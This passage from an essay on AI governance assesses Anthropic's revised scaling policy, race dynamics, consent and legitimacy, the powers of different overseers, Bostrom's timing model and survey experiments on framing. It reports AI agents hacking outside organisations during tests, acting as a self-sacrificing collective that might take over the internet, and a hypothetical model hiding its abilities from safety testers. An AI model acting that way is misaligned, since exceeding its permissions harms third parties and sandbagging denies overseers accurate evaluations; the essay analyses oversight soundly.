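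But the promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, though it would also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

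Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the language that implied a pause. The company argued, much as believers in stewardship do, that if it stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

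Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
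- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation resembles the race that Amodei describes, in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. The two promises are sensible in the situations they cover, since a company with a long lead has time to wait, and a company whose rivals are all careful loses little by matching them. The appendix containing both promises was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

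Karnofsky's defence goes further than the official one. He doesn't think a company pausing alone would be a good idea in most circumstances, and says causing such pauses was never a main goal of these policies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would be capable enough that the old policy seemed to require protecting them from theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause that could last years, or restrictions tight enough to have much the same effect.

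He also describes a "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to warn others of the danger, but he doesn't want Anthropic to promise one in advance.

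The trouble with this defence is that the grey zone could last until a disaster. If a pause requires compelling evidence of danger, and that evidence comes only when a model does something terrible, a developer will have a reason to continue until then. Williams and Freund make the related point that a company that pauses at great cost to itself gives a credible signal that it thinks the danger is serious, which could push governments to act. If the company published a report that the risk was too high but deployed the model anyway, the report would not have the same effect.

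Williams and Freund nevertheless came to think better of the revision than they had at first. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The company now publishes regular risk reports, which also cover internal models if those could pose significant additional risks. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints than retain a promise it wouldn't honor. They had never thought the company was likely to pause, and if they were right, the revision affected its reputation more than its conduct.

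### Incidents, pauses and a resignation

In summer 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. These incidents are relevant to whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, nine days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google.

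Amodei calls the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, less severe than OpenAI's. That may be fair, but being careful clearly didn't keep Anthropic's models under control. The companies differed more in how their incidents became public. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them itself. Gemini hacked three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. This is modest evidence that Anthropic is more open than Google.

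OpenAI then acted as a careful developer is supposed to. It paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. So Anthropic is not the only developer that holds back. A supporter of stewardship might credit pressure that Anthropic helped to create, but OpenAI had also just suffered the worst of the incidents, which would have given any company reason to be cautious.

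No incident prompted Anthropic's own six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted "proactively". A commenter on the post says that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic's February policy probably didn't require any of this, so the company held back more than it had promised to.

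The six-week delay may matter much less than it sounds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. In the break-even example, three days would lower the risk by at most 0.06 points.

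Lifland was more impressed by a less noticed change, Anthropic's plan to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. If Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, he expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

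The delay doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money so far. The company had raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market debut on record. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Shares move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have thought the delay would seriously hurt the company's prospects. A few weeks earlier, after looking at Anthropic's internal data, the evaluation group METR had estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Delaying one training run by six weeks hardly offsets that speedup.

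According to Hanania's *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over worries about misalignment, and his television interviews took the subject well beyond the internet. One resignation is weak evidence of how Anthropic compares with other companies. Safety researchers have left OpenAI too, and one of the best known, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. If many careful people left Anthropic, it would lose part of what is meant to make it safer.

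### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his September essay less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down.

AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The agents in that attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", some sacrificing themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

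He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine for such research.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

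1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

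Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects will "pull ahead". He wants an extra year or two, but he estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. So either the lead has to grow, which is why he wants tighter export controls, or China has to slow down too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for a deal with China.

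Amodei's reason for the limit is that Chinese developers would take the alignment risks that American ones are trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. But Amodei covers both possibilities in the passage that Bauschard quotes. Bauschard makes a stronger objection when he asks how a small lead in models would turn into military dominance, since the leading country would still have to build the drones.

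The heads of rival companies answered quickly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India notes. Admitting evaluators is the easiest part of the plan, because a company can do it without slowing down.

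### Every company can think itself the safest

In a 2015 email later disclosed in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. The two helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI, aiming to do better, and in 2023 Musk started xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative. Each of these efforts added another competitor to the race. The founders may all have sincerely believed that their own company was the safest, but they can't all have been right.

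Racing because one trusts only oneself might be called benevolent preemption, and it can make even well-meaning companies race. Suppose two companies care about nothing except avoiding disaster. Each one's AI really carries a 10% risk if it takes its time and 13% if it hurries. But each company wrongly believes that the other's AI is 10 points more dangerous than its own. A company that hurries alone always wins, and otherwise each wins half the time. Either company would estimate the risk of disaster like this:

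| | The other takes its time | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| We take our time | 15% | 23% |
| We hurry | 13% | 18% |

Each company thinks hurrying is safer whatever the other does, so both hurry, and the real risk rises from 10% to 13% even though neither is greedy. If each thought the other's AI was at most six percentage points more dangerous than its own, neither would gain by hurrying while the other took its time. Outside evaluators at both companies could therefore reduce the risk just by correcting each company's false belief about the other.

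Amodei rejects this way of thinking about other companies, but his claim that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first has the same structure. Defenders of the argument can reply that distrust is sometimes correct. If the rival's AI really were 10 points more dangerous, hurrying ahead of it would lower the risk from 15% to 13%. But a company's confidence in its own care is poor evidence of that care, because a careless company might be just as confident. Amodei concedes something similar about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote, in a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

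The same problem affects Amodei's promise to stop. He says he believes that AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. The promise means little unless Anthropic can say in advance what would change its mind.

### Self-interest and smaller rivals

Quartz read Amodei's earlier essay, from January 2026, partly as a "positioning statement". Warnings about a product's enormous power also advertise it, and a reputation for care attracts customers and staff. Alberto mentions the cynical view that the September essay was marketing ahead of the stock market listing. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha doesn't believe that Amodei's warnings are meant to protect his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe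 what is coming.

Nobody can know Amodei's motives for certain, and to some extent they don't matter. The Race to the Top is supposed to work through self-interest, so the fact that safety has been good for Anthropic's business doesn't count against it. Self-interest is a stronger objection where safety and profit conflict. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

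A company could also want strict rules because its smaller rivals can't afford them. A team of resident evaluators would cost a large company little of its revenue but could cripple a firm of 50 people. Anthropic's reply, in its scaling policy, is that whoever decides which companies must file safety analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. This protects a start-up that makes a modest product. It is less help to a newcomer that is about to catch up with Anthropic, because the newcomer would face the full cost just as it became a competitive threat. A defender of strict rules can answer that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

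Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic from the other side. They argue that if companies can't be safe alone because their rivals won't follow, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly address that complaint.

### The world without Anthropic

Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. Anthropic's conduct can show whether it keeps its word, but even perfect conduct couldn't establish this claim, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic.

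If Anthropic had never been founded, other things would have been different too. Its founders would have done other work. They might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or they might have made it faster, since several of them had worked on its most capable models. Anthropic's investors would have put their money elsewhere, and without a strong rival OpenAI might have felt less need to hurry.

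Even the clearest cases of influence are uncertain. Karnofsky developed the idea of scaling policies with METR, which was pitching it to developers, so without Anthropic another company might have been the first to adopt one. Within days of Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI promised to do so too, which strongly suggests that Anthropic's promise led to OpenAI's. But OpenAI had already been discussing how to slow down, and it might have invited evaluators anyway after the attack on Hugging Face.

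The harm is just as hard to measure. Claude's success has probably made OpenAI and Google work faster, but they were also competing with each other. Outsiders mostly see the companies' releases, while internal records might show which decisions were responses to Anthropic, and whether the companies responded by adding safeguards or by bringing releases forward.

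## The argument that the public should decide

A company might make the world safer and still have no right to take the risks it takes. People who use the public accountability frame think that developers need permission as well as good results. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Frontier developers expose everyone to a serious risk.
2. Nobody may do that to other people without their consent or the approval of a legitimate procedure, such as a law passed by an elected legislature.
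3. Frontier developers have neither.
4. So they should stop until they have one or the other.

Good intentions don't help, because well-meaning people need permission too.

### Consent and fair procedure

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A sensible passenger would refuse. A driver who jumped without asking would wrong his passengers, even if he were the best driver in the city and the car landed safely.

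Everyone imposes some risk on others, so requiring consent from each person at risk would rule out ordinary activities. If each pedestrian could veto traffic, nobody could drive. Häggström accepts this objection in *Full speed ahead!*, where he says that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence. He thinks that goes too far and instead asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

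But someone who votes no and loses hasn't consented to the risk. If the majority may still expose that person to it, it must be because the procedure was fair. Traffic works this way. Legislatures set speed limits and require licences and insurance, and a pedestrian who thinks the limits are too high can vote for someone who will lower them.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a procedure legitimate, but many deny that expertise is enough. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises several of their views. John Rawls thought political power was legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways that they can recognise. Daniel Viehoff argues that even real expertise gives no one a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund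 asks the expert who claims such a right: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Amodei probably knows more about AI than any senator, which is a reason for senators to listen to him, but on these views it is not enough to entitle him to decide.

Hélène Landemore instead defends democracy by arguing that diverse groups who deliberate together reach better decisions than individual experts. Her argument would give less support to a public decision if a few researchers understood the danger of AI much better than everyone else, whereas Viehoff's would be unaffected.

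Developers can answer that they already have permission. In a free country, people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and legislatures that know about AI have mostly chosen not to forbid it. This is a good defence of most new products, because courts can usually make a company compensate the people it harms, so society can let the company try first and judge it later. That reasoning doesn't extend to the risk of human extinction, because no court could compensate anyone for it.

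### What each overseer can demand

In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which people must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question them and pass judgement, and may then face consequences. So a company that says it is accountable should be able to say who can demand an explanation from it and what they can do if they dislike the answer.

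| Who oversees the company | What they can demand | What they can do if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Accounts, and votes on directors | Replace directors, sell their shares or sue |
| Outside evaluators | The access that the company agreed to give | Publish their findings, if their contract allows it, or leave |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a case | Award damages or order the company to stop |
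| Regulators | Whatever documents and tests the law entitles them to | Fine the company or restrict its product |
| Voters | Explanations from politicians | Elect different politicians |

Shareholders can act quickly, but most want a return on their money. The Financial Express editorial questions whether companies can police a race on which their valuations depend. It reports that the five largest data-centre builders issued about $35 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024 and about $170 billion in roughly the first nine months of 2026, so lenders want a return too. It concludes that companies can't be "racers, rule-makers, and referees" at once.

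Voters have the best claim to speak for the people at risk, but they have the least direct power over a company. They must elect legislators who pass a law that a regulator then enforces, and this can take longer than training several generations of models.

### Critics who want a halt and critics of corporate power

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute complained in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than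 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and well-known figures from the left and right.

The Statement would give both the public and scientists a veto. Even a demonstrably safe superintelligence would stay illegal until people wanted it, and if 80% of people voted to go ahead while scientists still disagreed about the danger, the ban would remain. The signatories therefore want more than public control. They also left open how many people must agree for buy-in to be "strong" and whether those people must live in more than one country, which probably helped such a varied group to sign.

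David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the University of Montreal, would go further. He told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". This would stop companies from training better models now, including ones far short of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting progress before AI can automate AI research, because capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to intervene after that point.

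The AI Now Institute starts from the power that companies already have. It objects that the people who are supposed to oversee the industry often come from it. Its examples from the Trump administration include Michael Kratsios, formerly of the AI company Scale AI, and Jacob Helberg of Palantir. AI Now also reports that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government didn't support it enough. The Trump administration removed the conditions that the Biden administration had attached to its help for the industry.

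Critics who fear extinction and critics who want public control of AI can support the same audit law, but they would probably disagree about a government project to build AGI under strict safety rules and sell it to the army. If a company proved that its superintelligence was completely safe and then kept it for itself, someone who feared only extinction would be relieved, but AI Now would be more worried than before. Krueger would have what he asked for if nobody ever built anything more capable than today's models, but AI Now would still object to police and armies using those models without enough public control.

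### Evaluators, trusts and boards

If a developer's newest model hid some of its abilities during safety tests, and the chief executive heard about this but wanted to keep using the model for internal research, who could stop her?

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. They would have a good chance of finding out, because they would have roughly the same access as employees, but they couldn't give orders. They could warn the directors or the public if their agreement with the company allowed it, and the company could end a voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports embedded evaluators but warned that oversight must not itself become concentrated in a few companies, according to The Indian Express. A handful of evaluation groups that depended on the leading developers for access would have a reason to stay on good terms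 with them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. As Anthropic described it in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors, and over time they gain the right to choose a majority, which could dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The Trust gives Anthropic a second group of stewards who are less tempted by money than the first, but it gives the public no say at any stage.

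OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave public officials a small role. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Its non-profit foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the directors, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these terms and can object if OpenAI breaks its commitments to them. Other members of the public have much less power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for neglecting the public benefit.

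OpenAI has also shown how hard it can be to use a legal power. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its right to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board couldn't run the company without them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

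In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. He also acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company. He controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who refuses to approve a release.

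### State and European law

A law can make oversight compulsory. Illinois SB 315 requires audits, so a company can't withdraw from them when they become inconvenient. But an auditor's report is only information until a prosecutor, an investor or a customer acts on it. The value of an audit also depends heavily on who pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

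Two California bills concern the people who audit and certify AI. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would gain a defence if someone sued over an injury. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also weaken the courts' power to make companies pay. If certifiers competed for customers, the most lenient might attract the most developers.

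The European Union has the strongest powers of any of these overseers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

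But the Commission's powers mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe. The chief executive in the example wants to use hers internally, so the Commission might never hear of it. The Indian Express reports that the US Senate is considering proposals that would make developers show how they keep models safe and submit them to government-backed tests, and would let courts block the release of the most dangerous ones. A power to block releases would also leave a gap for models used internally. The evaluators are the people most likely to discover the problem, but they can't stop her, and the officials who can stop a release might not find out.

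The two kinds of overseer would work better together. A law could require embedded evaluators to report serious findings to a regulator, forbid companies from dismissing evaluators who do so, and let the regulator suspend internal use. OpenAI itself has asked for mandatory national rules on independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting.

### When voters choose to race

The public might not choose caution, although people who want it to decide usually expect it to. One could say that the American public has already chosen to race by electing Trump, who calls the idea of robots taking over a "hoax" and refuses to slow AI down.

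Trump's election is weak evidence that voters consented to his approach to AI, because the election was also about prices, immigration and much else. The Indian Express reports that Barack Obama has urged Democrats to make AI regulation central to their programme, so Americans may soon get a clearer choice. Consent also has to be informed. Voters who believe a president's false assurance that AI is safe haven't agreed to its risks, just as a patient hasn't agreed to the risk of an operation if the surgeon said there was none. Trump's supporters can reply that exaggerated warnings mislead voters just as badly.

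If a well-informed majority voted to race, people who objected only because the public hadn't been asked would no longer have an objection. Krueger would still object because he thinks the technology could kill everyone, and so would the signatories of the Statement if scientists still disagreed. The institute's own polling suggests that Americans would choose caution. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. But a campaign's poll on a single question is weak evidence of how people would vote after hearing both sides.

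### People without a vote

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American company builds an AI that escapes control, the other 96% will suffer too, but American voters can't consent to that risk for them. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply defending Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence points out that voters and governments "care relatively little" about people in other countries. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, which would give foreigners reason to fear even an AI that works as its makers intend.

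International law offers foreigners a little protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. A precedent for holding a state responsible for harm across its border dates from 1941, when a tribunal ruled that Canada was responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms and forests in the United States. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal could put a price on the damage afterwards.

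The EU gives some foreigners a more practical kind of power, because American companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people and it can restrict their access. A small country doesn't have a large enough market to do the same.

Häggström's global majority would in principle include everyone, but nobody has a way to hold such a vote, and China's government would probably answer for its more than one billion people. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants the world's consent before superintelligence is built. It is less of a problem for those who think governments should at least ask their own citizens. That would be fairer than letting a few companies decide, but it would still leave out most of humanity.

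### Incumbents and the concentration of power

Some opponents of new rules think that AI companies are frightening the public to win protection for themselves. David Sacks said in April 2026 that Anthropic was good at product releases and at "scaring people". Such critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and propaganda. It released the full model about nine months later, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse". The example is weaker than they suggest because GPT-2, unlike today's models, couldn't run code or attack a computer network.

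The complaint about incumbents is an argument for accountability. If Anthropic and OpenAI write rules that suit themselves, the remedy is for people who don't work for them to write the rules. Dorsey seems to accept this much. He supports independent evaluation, wants outside researchers to be able to examine the technology, and wrote that protecting a company's commercial advantage "is not a 'safety goal'".

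Zuckerberg's deeper objection is that any body able to control superintelligence would itself be dangerous. His essay argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same holds for businesses, cybersecurity and relations between citizens and the state, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence and let people check one another. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk. He proposes that companies share unfinished models with the government so that it can strengthen important computer systems before the models are released.

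It is reasonable to fear that an agency that decided who could use superintelligence might one day use that power against its critics, and that voters might then be unable to remove the government that ran the agency.

Zuckerberg's examples favor his argument, however. Lawyers oppose each other one at a time, so neither has an advantage if they are equally capable. A person who releases an engineered virus has no single opponent, and everyone else has to be protected. He says that harmful biological misuse has been rare and that companies should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but by then it could be too late.

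Zuckerberg does discuss people losing control of AI, although Platformer objected that he worries about someone monopolising it instead. He accepts that an AI improving itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then match the rest of the world with 1% of the world's computing power. This undermines his own solution, which is to reserve most computing power for people's own goals. At that ratio, even reserving 98% would not be enough unless everyone else's AI improved too.

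The essay also appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* contrasts Zuckerberg's praise for balanced power with his cuts to Meta's non-engineering staff.

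Even if Zuckerberg is right about monopolies, giving people a product isn't the same as asking whether they want it to exist. Someone who never uses a Meta agent would still be affected by what the agents did.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and many of them might live if a safe superintelligence cured their diseases. They haven't consented to a delay, just as others haven't consented to the risk of building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, examines the deaths that a delay might allow. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

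In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or if *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

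Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more danger than people face from dying in the meantime. By his formula, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. It gives these results:

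| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch when the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If safety work hardly helps, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it helps a great deal, a short wait is enough. In Bostrom's later models, people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, and should usually wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better. Bostrom tentatively favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, because researchers learn most when they can study the real system.

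In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work put at the centre and whom many living people care about. If extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who might come later, a much longer wait could be worthwhile. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway.

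Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon explains the risk and the patient decides. Launching superintelligence would be like performing the same operation on billions of patients at once, and Bostrom himself shows that their interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then by the same formula someone who expects to live five more years should want to launch once the risk falls to 65%, while someone who expects to live 70 more should want to wait until it falls to 11%. The difference in their life expectancies explains why they disagree but does not determine whose preference should prevail.

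Bostrom also gives a reason to distrust a public decision. The people who influence policy are rarely very old or very sick, so it may always suit them to wait a little longer. Their successors may feel the same when the agreed date arrives, so a temporary pause could become permanent. He worries too that enforcing a pause might require an oppressive global authority, or that the work would continue in secret. An accountable pause could reduce the risk of endless delay by ending on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it, but it would not address secret projects.

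Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom allows that what people say they want may not be good for them, since they may be wrong about the facts or their own interests. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however foolish the refusal seems. But that patient decides only for himself, whereas a majority that voted to wait would also decide for people who would die before the wait ended. A company that launched superintelligence early would likewise decide for everyone who wanted to wait. Either choice would overrule many people, who would have more reason to accept it if they had a say in it.

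## Experiments and surveys on how frames affect opinion

Anyone who wants the public to decide how companies develop AI needs to know what people want and how much their answers depend on how the question is framed. Researchers use polls to measure what people want and experiments to test whether a frame changes it.

### What an experiment adds to a poll

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different message or none at all, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment gives large groups much the same mix of ages, politics and opinions at the start, so if their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message is probably the cause. An ordinary poll can't establish what caused a difference in opinion. If a poll finds that people who follow news about China are more eager to win the AI race, the news may have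 persuaded them, or they may follow it because they were already worried about China.

One short message rarely changes many minds, so experiments need many participants to detect its effect. If half of the people who read no message want stricter rules for AI, and each of two groups has 500 people, chance alone could make the groups differ by six percentage points. That would hide the effect of a message that raised support by three points. With 3,000 people in each group, chance rarely produces a gap of more than 2.5 points.

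Polls are better than experiments at showing how many people hold a view, provided the sample represents the population. Experiments are also artificial. Participants usually read a message once, without a rebuttal, whereas a voter might hear every week for years that America must beat China, and hear the opposite almost as often.

### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested the competition frame and two replies to it in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars. One group read nothing more. Each of the other groups read one of three short news articles:

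- A senior national security official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed for people to use AI for the good of all.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

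Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure is the drop in how strongly people agreed, not the share of people who changed sides. The other two articles had little effect.

The official's failure to persuade anyone is weak evidence against the competition frame. Even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment measured only what the official's argument added to that news. It is also unclear why Musk's warning of war persuaded readers and Hawking's did not. Readers may have trusted Musk more, Hawking's appeal to common humanity may have weakened his warning, or the difference may be partly chance.

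On average, participants weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Those who read Musk's warning were more likely to see the policies as conflicting. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race must explain how military investment would affect the chances of cooperation.

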